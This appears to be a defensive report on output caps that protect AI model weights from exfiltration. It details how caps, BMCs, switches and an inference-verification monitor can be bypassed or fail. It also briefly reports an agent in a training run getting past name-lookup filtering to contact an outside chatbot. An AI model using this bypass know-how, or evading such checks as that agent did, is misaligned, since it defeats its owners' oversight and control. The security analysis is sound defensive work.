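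Moore and his collaborators have since used AI models to analyse BMC and similar firmware from 40 manufacturers and confirmed 123 new flaws, nine of them critical. Most require a valid login, but four attack chains, on three manufacturers' software, require none. In the sample from corporate networks, already known flaws left 8.3 percent of the devices open to an attacker without credentials, and the new ones raised that to 29.2 percent. These networks may be less carefully run than an AI company's. But the result suggests that an internal management network shouldn't be treated as safe because outsiders can't reach it, particularly as the equivalent figure for devices on the public internet was lower, at 22.9 percent.

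In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, NVIDIA's security researchers report finding 18 flaws in data-centre BMC firmware and writing nine working exploits. They warn that a compromised BMC can provide lasting, hidden access to an entire fleet. US agencies had already published guidance on hardening BMCs in 2023. According to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, the guidance describes BMC firmware as highly privileged and outside the operating system's controls.

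An intruder in the BMC can also keep their access after the owner responds to a theft. A BMC's firmware and accounts are on a memory chip that the host's operating system never writes to, so reinstalling the server doesn't change them. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, a malicious program on HPE's BMCs that pretended to install firmware upgrades and stayed in place. If an owner detects a theft after two days, reinstalls the server and puts it back into service with the weights while the BMC is still compromised, the thief can continue where they stopped. The owner needs to check the BMC's firmware from outside the BMC, or replace the board, before the server handles the weights again.

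### Attackers inside network devices

In August 2025 the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from a dozen other countries issued a joint advisory about hackers backed by the Chinese state. They had been taking over routers at telecoms companies and other networks around the world, mostly through flaws that already had published fixes. The hackers changed the routers' access lists to admit their own addresses and captured traffic that contained administrators' logins. The agencies recommended managing such devices over a separate network.

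The advisory concerns espionage against telephone and internet traffic, not AI companies, but the hackers changed the kind of setting an output cap depends on. An attacker with the same control of a top-of-rack switch could delete the limit on one port, or exempt one destination from it, and leave the rest of the configuration intact. If they also had root on the server, they could send 1 TB in seconds. Control of the switch would also let them edit its logs and counters, so the owner would need another device to detect the theft.

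If the top-of-rack switch, the next switch and the gateway all accept the same administrator's password, an attacker who records a login at one of them could log in to all three and remove all the nested caps. Hardware keys prevent the attacker from reusing a recorded login. Separate accounts limit the damage if the attacker finds some other way in. Using different manufacturers for the two layers of switches would keep one flaw from affecting both, though engineers would then have two systems to learn and patch.

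### What the published guidance covers

Public guidance on AI data centres has more to offer on management networks than on output caps.

NIST SP 800-239, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson, describes out-of-band networks for BMCs and lists firmware among the most significant threats. Its BMC risks include remote access through insecure interfaces and attacks from the BMC on the host. It does not discuss attacks from a compromised host on its BMC, which are the ones that matter for a cap. The draft also recommends that a person approve critical actions, such as releasing a model to customers. Raising a cap would fit the same rule.

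The draft covers output limits in a single sentence, which notes that gateways in some high-security data centres "can be rate-limited". It does not specify a rate, who or what should enforce it, or who may change it. Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September 2026, so a later version could add these details. The draft is voluntary, but lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) point out that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts and expect this one may too.

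RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns that level into 262 specific controls. RAND adapted them from the NIST catalogue SP 800-53 to address 31 attack methods it considers highly feasible, and expects that a company could introduce them within six to twelve months. RAND's summary of the framework mentions neither management networks nor output caps. The NIST catalogue does include controls that route administrators' access through a dedicated interface and require two people to authorise a change, and an owner can apply both to a cap whether or not a standard for AI weights requires it.

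The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) addresses management most directly of the three. The US think tank compared widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It concluded that BMCs, orchestration, firmware management and network management form a "blast radius multiplier", meaning that a break-in to one of them can spread across a whole cluster. The foundation recommends that, until a dedicated standard exists, companies treat the management plane as a "Tier-0" network, the most sensitive layer, whose loss would give an attacker everything else. It also recommends that they isolate this network, monitor it where they can, harden access to BMCs and vet their firmware suppliers.

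The foundation's published summary does not recommend capping output, even though it names theft of the weights as a main threat. This may be because the analysis covers training, in which servers exchange enormous volumes of data. The foundation argues that inspecting traffic at such speeds may be infeasible. An inference service's output is small and crosses a clear boundary, so it is much easier to cap.

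Only the SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues) requires an outbound limit, and it avoids part of the management problem by making the limit physical. An owner who wants a configurable limit has to combine the guidance on management networks with a cap that none of the other three documents specifies.

### What the separation costs

Keeping control of the limiter away from the server slows emergency changes. If a new feature pushes a group of servers above its cap, the switch drops customers' answers until two people have signed a new limit. The owner can approve a small emergency margin in advance. For example, the owner might let one on-call engineer raise a server's cap from 1 to 2 MB per second for four hours, which would let out at most an extra 14.4 GB, or 1.4 percent of a 1 TB model. The facility-wide cap would stay the same, so a dishonest engineer could not multiply the extra output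 by raising the caps on many servers.

Requiring two approvers also takes more people. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time employees before holidays and illness. Keeping two independent approvers on duty at all times would take nine or ten. On-call rotas are much cheaper, and a large company already has separate network and security teams that could share the work. At a small company, the same few engineers may run the servers, the switches and the gateway, and separate accounts will not stop one of them from being tricked or bribed. Such a company would gain more from a slow physical link, which needs no approver.

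Finally, a separate management network can fail. If it does, the caps keep working because the data plane does not need a management connection, but nobody can change them remotely. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The company reported that its out-of-band network was also down, and that the engineers it sent to the sites lost time getting through physical security and into the equipment.

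The usual remedy is an emergency route, such as a console server, which gives administrators direct access to a rack's equipment when the network is down. Console servers are also attractive targets, and Moore's scan found 6,345 of them exposed to the public internet. An emergency route to an enforcer needs hardware keys, should stay disconnected until somebody on site plugs it in, and must be listed among the things that someone with root access to the server might reach.

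Waiting to raise a cap during such a failure costs money, but being unable to cut off a thief could mean losing the weights. At 1 MB per second, one server would send 21.6 GB in a six-hour outage, about 2 percent of a 1 TB model. An attacker who controlled the whole fleet, under a facility cap of 50 MB per second, could send the entire model in that time. The owner therefore needs somebody on site at all hours who knows which cable carries the facility's outgoing traffic and has permission to unplug it.

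## How external limits fail

An output cap can fail without anybody changing its settings. Weights may leave by a route the enforcer doesn't measure, or a fault may switch the limit off for a few seconds. A single mistake can also disable two caps that the owner thought were independent. Even a cap that works perfectly lets some data through.

### Routes that miss the enforcer

A cap on a switch port covers only the cable plugged into that port. Many server boards have one or two built-in network ports besides the fast card the owner added. A technician might connect one of them to install the operating system and forget to unplug it. At 1 Gb/s, an attacker could send 1 TB through it in 2.2 hours. Data can also leave through the port of the baseboard management controller (BMC), so that port needs its own cap.

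An attacker could use the networks that connect GPUs to move the weights to a machine with a looser cap, even though these networks may have no exit to the outside. In the data centre layout that Guo and Tomlinson describe, one link, such as NVLink, joins the GPUs within a rack, and another network, such as InfiniBand, joins the racks. Thiergart and colleagues want the GPUs to encrypt everything they send over these links. That protects against somebody tapping the cable, but an attacker who already has readable weights on a server can still send them to neighbouring machines.

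If a compromised server can write to storage, data can leave later through the storage systems. In Guo and Tomlinson's layout, these systems exchange data with outside systems and may share models with other organisations.

Backups are a greater danger because they can remove the advantage the defender gets from the weights being large and slow to send out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lists a theft route that starts with an attacker copying an encrypted backup of the weights. The attacker then needs only the key from the protected network. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, which takes 32 microseconds to send at 1 MB per second. The owner therefore has to cap the data leaving every place that stores a copy of the weights, including encrypted copies, and keep the keys in hardware that does not release them.

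Permitted helper services can also carry data out. For example, an internal name server may forward lookups to outside name servers. The inference server's port cap counts these lookups, but they bypass the gateway and its tighter limits. A name can be up to 255 bytes long, so 1,000 lookups a second could carry 1 TB out in about 45 days. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past the filtering of name lookups and contacted an outside chatbot.

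Finally, people carry data out on drives. Servers often keep a copy of the weights on a local disk so they can restart quickly. If the disk fails and a technician returns it to the manufacturer, the weights go with it. A remote attacker would need help from someone on site to exploit this, but an insider would not.

| Route | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Second network port | A switch reports a link or device address that isn't on the owner's list | Block spare ports on servers and switches |
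| BMC port | Much more traffic than sensor readings need | A separate cap, on a network with no exit |
| GPU networks | Traffic to a server outside the group that runs the model | A fixed list of partners and no route out |
| Storage | An inference server tries to write | Read-only access |
| Name lookup and other helpers | Many requests for names that nobody has used before | Refuse outside names and count requests |
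| Removable media | A drive is missing from the stock list | Encrypt drives and destroy failed ones on site |

To find these routes, the owner can trace every connection from the server outwards:

1. List every port on the server, including unused ones, the BMC's port, the GPU links, USB sockets and any wireless chip.
2. Follow each cable to the next device and write down which enforcer, if any, counts the bytes on the way.
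3. List every machine that this device can send to, and trace those connections too.
4. Stop when a route reaches a capped exit or a device with no way out.

Guo and Tomlinson's layout is a useful checklist because it divides the computing environment into computing, storage, access and management zones. It omits the building, power and cooling, which they leave to a separate document, so the owner has to add those to the checklist.

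A list of routes based on network diagrams describes what the owner meant to build. The owner should compare it with a month of traffic records from the facility's outside links. Any internal address in the records but not on the list belongs to a missed route. Somebody should also inspect the racks, because a forgotten cable that carries no traffic won't appear in the records.

### Faults in the enforcer

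A cap may not apply while the device enforcing it restarts. If a switch forwards traffic for two seconds before it loads the limit, a server with a 400 Gb/s port can send 100 GB, so ten such restarts are enough to send out a 1 TB model. A firmware update can also remove the limit if it resets the switch to its default settings. The device's log may show a gap between the port coming on and the rule taking effect. The remedy is to keep the server's port off at startup until a separate program confirms that the rule is in place.

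Devices can also accept a limit and then apply a different one. On several switches made by Extreme Networks, a limit below the hardware's minimum becomes zero, and the only warning is a message in the log. The minimum is 22,000 bits per second on the SLX 9540 and 26,000 on the SLX 9640. If an owner replaced an SLX 9540 with an SLX 9640 and kept a BMC cap of 24,000 bits (3 KB) per second, the limit would become zero. That could either block all traffic or remove the limit, so it needs testing. A switch that has run out of space for policers may also list a limit that its chip never installed. Neither fault shows in the configuration file, but both can be found by sending test traffic above the cap.

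Backup paths often lack the output cap. If the main link fails, routers redirect traffic within seconds, and the backup router may not have the cap because its administrators have never seen it carry inference traffic. The gap usually goes unnoticed until then. An attacker may not be able to cause the failure but can wait for one. The owner should install the cap on both paths, split the allowance between them, and unplug the main link during a test to check that the cap still holds.

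Two paths can also be active all the time, as with the linked switches that NetworkLessons describes. Cisco's *Guidelines And Limitations* warns that each module in a Nexus 7000 switch polices traffic independently, which can affect a limit on a bundle of cables spread over several modules. Extreme Networks' switches apply a bundle's configured rate to each chip core separately, so a bundle spread over two cores can carry up to twice that rate.

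Exemptions from a cap tend to outlive their purpose. An engineer might exempt one address during a storage migration, and six months later that address may belong to another machine, which inherits the exemption. An exemption that has matched no packets for weeks, or whose requester has left the company, is probably out of date. Exemptions should expire automatically, as temporary increases in the cap do.

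### A cap multiplied by resets

Resets can raise a cap without changing the number in its settings, because a re-created token bucket starts full again. If a reset happens every T seconds, the most that a server can send over a long period is

effective rate = R + B/T

where R is the refill rate and B the bucket's depth. Suppose a switch port has a cap of 1 MB per second, and the owner's orchestrator reinstalls every rule once a minute to correct accidental changes. The switch handles this by deleting the old bucket and creating a new one.

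| Bucket depth | Effective rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB | 1.002 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| 1.2 MB | 1.02 MB/s | 11.3 days |
| 500 MB | 9.3 MB/s | 30 hours |

With a small bucket, the resets caused by reinstalling the rule shorten the theft by less than half an hour. With the 500 MB depth from Juniper's example of policing database traffic, they make the theft more than nine times as fast. A program that reads the settings back would still find a limit of 1 MB per second and report no problem. A byte count at the next device along the route would reveal the fault, because it could reach as much as 806 GB in a day when the cap should allow 86.4 GB. The remedies are to keep the bucket small and reinstall a rule only when it differs from the approved one.

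A daily budget is more vulnerable to resets than a rate limit. Suppose a DPU limits output to 1 MB per second and 20 GB a day, and keeps the daily count in working memory. An attacker sending data at the full rate uses up the budget in about five and a half hours. If the DPU restarts every five hours, the count never reaches the limit, and the time to steal 1 TB falls from 50 days to 11.6. An attacker who controls the server's BMC may be able to cause those restarts, because the DPU often shares the server's power. The owner can detect resets by checking whether the count ever goes backwards. To keep the count through a restart, the owner can store it permanently or keep it in a switch that the server cannot restart.

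Budgets also depend on the clock. If the enforcer takes the date from a time server, a wrong date could start a new day early and refill the allowance. The enforcer can avoid this by measuring elapsed time itself and treating a sudden jump in the date as a fault.

### Failing open or closed

When an enforcer breaks, it either lets all traffic through (fails open) or lets none through (fails closed). The same device may fail either way, depending on the fault. A switch without power fails closed because packets have no other way through. But if a program on a DPU enforces the limit and crashes, the card's hardware may keep forwarding packets without the limit. Some security devices contain a relay that joins the incoming and outgoing cables when the power fails, so that a broken device doesn't interrupt the network.

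The case for failing open is that faults are common and thefts are rare, so most faults happen when no attacker is present. Stopping the service then costs the company money and harms customers who depend on it. Frequent outages can also weaken security, because engineers rushing to restore service may run a cable around the enforcer and leave it there.

The case for failing closed is that an attacker may be able to cause the fault, and 20 seconds without a limit is enough time to steal the model. The company can restart a service after an outage, but it can't recover stolen weights.

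How much failing closed disrupts service depends on where the enforcer sits. If a DPU stops one server out of 1,000, the service loses 0.1 percent of its capacity, and other servers can take over the work. If the only gateway stops, every customer loses access. Failing closed is therefore an easy choice for caps on individual servers, but a gateway needs spare enforcers. Even with spares, two half-hour outages a year would take the service down for about 0.01 percent of the year, which seems acceptable for protecting a company's most valuable model.

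Redundancy is hard to arrange because a spare device must not add a fresh output allowance. Thiergart and colleagues face a similar problem with the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, and they list redundancy for encryptors that fail closed among their unresolved questions.

An owner who can't accept any outage at the gateway could let it fail open behind a slower physical link. Sending 1 TB over a 1 Gb/s cable would take an attacker 2.2 hours, long enough for somebody on site to unplug it. This works only if the fault triggers an alarm that a person answers at once.

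### Leakage under a working cap

An output cap limits slow data theft and data hidden in answers because both use bytes that the enforcer counts. It limits signals hidden in packet timing only indirectly, and it has no effect on data sent by radio or sound.

A patient attacker can avoid attention by staying well below the cap. A busy server sends about 20 KB of text a second, so an extra 2 KB might look like ordinary variation in demand. At that rate, stealing 1 TB would take 16 years from one server but less than six days from 1,000. Alarms on individual servers would probably miss this. The owner should compare the fleet's outgoing bytes with the tokens that customers received, because a steady 10 percent surplus is easier to spot in the total. *Verifying LLM Inference* also recommends letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request, so the attacker would have to keep sending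 prompts.

An output cap does almost nothing to protect small secrets. RAND notes that insights into training models more efficiently can leak through low-bandwidth channels, such as conversations or a visible screen. It estimates that such advances roughly triple effective computing power each year. An attacker could send a one-page description of such an insight through any cap that still allows a usable service.

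### Data hidden in valid answers

The check proposed in *Verifying LLM Inference*, in which a trusted server repeats a random sample of the work, limits how much of the weights an attacker can hide in ordinary text. For each sampled answer, that server does the following:

1. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in one pass, which gives the model's probabilities for every position in the answer. This uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating text.
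2. It recreates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token an honest server would have chosen at each position.
3. It scores the token that the customer actually received by estimating how likely an honest server was to choose it, given small rounding differences between runs.
4. It accepts tokens with a high enough score. It calls the others "suspicious" if they were among the model's top few guesses and "dangerous" if they were not.

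Counting the tokens that the check would accept at each position gives a limit on hidden data. If the check would accept only one token, the attacker can't hide anything there. If it would accept two, the attacker can hide one bit by using one token to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. In general, n acceptable tokens allow log₂ n bits. A suspicious token from the model's top eight guesses counts as three bits, and a dangerous token counts as about 16 because it could be any token in the vocabulary. The sum over all positions is the most data the attacker can hide, whatever encoding they use.

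The researchers tested the method on answers to 500 real chatbot prompts, using four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Only about 2 percent of positions had more than one plausible token. The ceiling of under 0.5 percent and the resulting 200-fold slowdown come from the largest of the four, a Qwen model.

That slowdown assumes that the attacker would otherwise use all 16 bits of each token, which would produce gibberish that a much simpler filter could catch. An attacker who wants the text to look natural can hide far fewer bits. If that attacker could hide one bit per token, a ceiling of 0.5 percent of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits per token, would slow the theft about 12-fold. For 1,000 servers that each generate 5,000 tokens a second, the time to send 1 TB would rise from about 19 days to 230. This is still a large gain, and the check uses no bandwidth.

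The check's false-alarm rate is unclear, because the paper gives it as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻² percent in another. If the owner checked every token from a server generating 5,000 a second, the first rate would wrongly flag 50 honest tokens a second, and the second would flag one every two seconds. Either way, a single flagged token is not proof of an attack, so the security team has to add up scores by customer, server or period. The researchers leave the choice of grouping to the company because it depends on how the attacker spreads the data.

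If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data and the attacker can't predict which answers will be sampled, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

The ceiling assumes an uncompromised checking server and ordinary token-by-token generation. Many companies speed up their services with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely draft, which would give an attacker more tokens to choose from. The checking server also holds a copy of the weights, but it needs to send little more than its verdicts, so the owner can cap its output much more tightly than that of the inference servers.

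### Timing signals and physical emissions

An attacker can also encode data in the delays between packets. A byte cap limits this indirectly because every packet counts toward the cap. Under a cap of 1 MB per second, a server can send at most 25,000 packets a second, even if each contains only its 40 bytes of headers. If a listener could distinguish 16 different delays, each packet would carry four bits through its timing, for a total of 12.5 KB per second, or about 1 percent of the cap. A gateway that re-sends the text at its own pace removes most of the signal, and fixed-rate sending from a DPU is designed to do the same.

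Physical emissions can carry data out of a server without using the network. MIRI surveyed the published experiments, and the table shows how long it would take to send 1 TB at some of the speeds they reached.

| Channel | Measured speed | Equipment needed on site | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips, at very short range | 300 kb/s | Receiver | 309 days |
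| The same, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kb/s | Receiver | 2.5 years |
| Changes in a processor's power use, read from the power line | 1 kb/s | Receiver | about 250 years |
| Ultrasound through 0.7 m of air | 800 kb/s | Transmitter and receiver | 116 days |
| Ultrasound through 63.5 mm of steel | 17.4 Mb/s | Transmitter and receiver | 5.3 days |

An attacker with only root access to the server can use the first three channels, but needs an accomplice to put a receiver nearby. The faster channels also require someone to plant a transmitter. These channels are much less attractive to a remote thief than a forgotten network port, and guards and inspections matter more against them than the cap does.

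The physics gives defenders something to work with. The Shannon-Hartley theorem sets the highest possible data rate of a channel as

C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

where W is the width of the frequency band and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The defender can weaken the signal with metal walls and filters, or add noise with a jammer. To hold a radio band 1 GHz wide to 1 kilobit per second, the signal has to be more than a million times weaker than the noise. MIRI's example design puts an enclosure, power filters, jammers and sensors around groups of eight racks. It estimates the cost of the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has built the design. It is also meant for an inspector who distrusts the data centre's owner, a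 harder case than an owner trying to stop a thief.

### When two enforcers fall together

Two caps in series protect the weights well only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each cap's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance rises to about 1 in 900.

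Two layers of caps can fail together if they share a supplier. NVIDIA, for example, makes both BlueField cards and data-centre switches, so a company that uses one for each layer depends on a single manufacturer's security. Buying another brand doesn't always help, because switches from different brands can contain the same forwarding chip. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors from different manufacturers, one after the other, on each connection between buildings. They don't extend this rule to the devices that limit bandwidth, although the same reasoning applies. The NIST catalogue they build on warns that variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings.

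Shared administration can be worse than shared hardware, since one person or tool can make the same mistake on both the DPU and the switch. Data rates are easy to get wrong because networks use bits and files use bytes. If an engineer enters 8 megabytes per second instead of 8 megabits in a template that configures both devices, both caps become eight times too high, and the time to steal 1 TB falls from 11.6 days to 35 hours. If a separate team calculates each device's cap from an agreed theft time, one team's mistake affects only one device.

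Other shared causes are easier to overlook, such as a common power supply, time server or login system. The owner can look for them by listing everything each enforcer needs to work and marking whatever appears on both lists. Removing them all is rarely possible, but replacing one configurable cap with a slow physical link removes several at once.

### Testing a cap

NIST's control SC-7(10) requires tests of whether data can leak out, but each organisation decides how often to run them, and Thiergart and colleagues do not set a frequency either. Because restarts and updates are a common cause of faults, the owner should test on a regular schedule and after each firmware update or change of cabling.

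A drill needs a test server with the same settings as the real ones, and a receiving machine outside that belongs to the company:

1. Fill a large file with random data instead of weights. Equipment on the way can't compress it, and losing it does no harm.
2. Give a team root on the test server and ask them to send the file out by every route in the inventory, without telling the people who watch the alarms.
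3. Measure how much arrives and compare it with the most that the token bucket should allow, B + R·t.
4. Record how long the staff take to notice and cut the connection.

With a cap of 1 MB per second and a 100 KB bucket, at most 600.1 MB can leave in ten minutes. If 1.2 GB arrives, the server probably has two paths out, each with its own allowance. A large bucket can produce a similar excess, but a 20-minute test distinguishes the two. A second path would let out about 2.4 GB in that time, while a large bucket would let out about 1.8 GB because it adds its extra data only once. A test shorter than the interval between any automatic resets can miss them.

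The fourth step matters as much as the third, because the cap only buys time to respond.

Fault injection means breaking parts of the system on purpose while the test server sends as fast as it can. The safest place to start is a test rack with the same models and firmware as the production racks.

| Fault to cause | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Cut the enforcer's power and restore it | No traffic passes until the rule is back |
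| Stop the program that applies the limit | Traffic stops, or falls to a fixed lower limit |
| Unplug the main link | The total over the backup path stays under the same cap |
| Install new firmware | The rate, bucket depth and access lists still match the approved file |
| Disconnect the gateways from their shared count | Each gateway stops when it has used the tokens it holds |
| Move the enforcer's clock forward by a day | The daily budget does not refill |

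Between drills, the owner can compare the byte counts of two devices on the same route, such as a DPU and the switch port it plugs into. The counts never match exactly, because the devices count different headers. The gap is about 1 percent for full-size packets but nearly 10 percent for 200-byte packets, so the owner should first measure the usual ratio and then raise an alarm when it changes.

Older counters can hide a theft completely. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after about 4.3 GB, which takes 72 minutes at 1 MB per second. At that rate, a program that reads it once a day would miss up to 20 complete cycles, or 86 GB. A 64-bit counter avoids the problem.

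It is unclear whether anyone has published a test of an output cap on a production inference service. *Verifying LLM Inference*, which has a co-author from Anthropic, says the company uses egress limits but doesn't describe any test of them. The published experiments are smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's traffic measurements and the IOValve tests each used two servers. For the inference check, researchers calculated the most an attacker could hide but did not have anyone try to smuggle weights past it.
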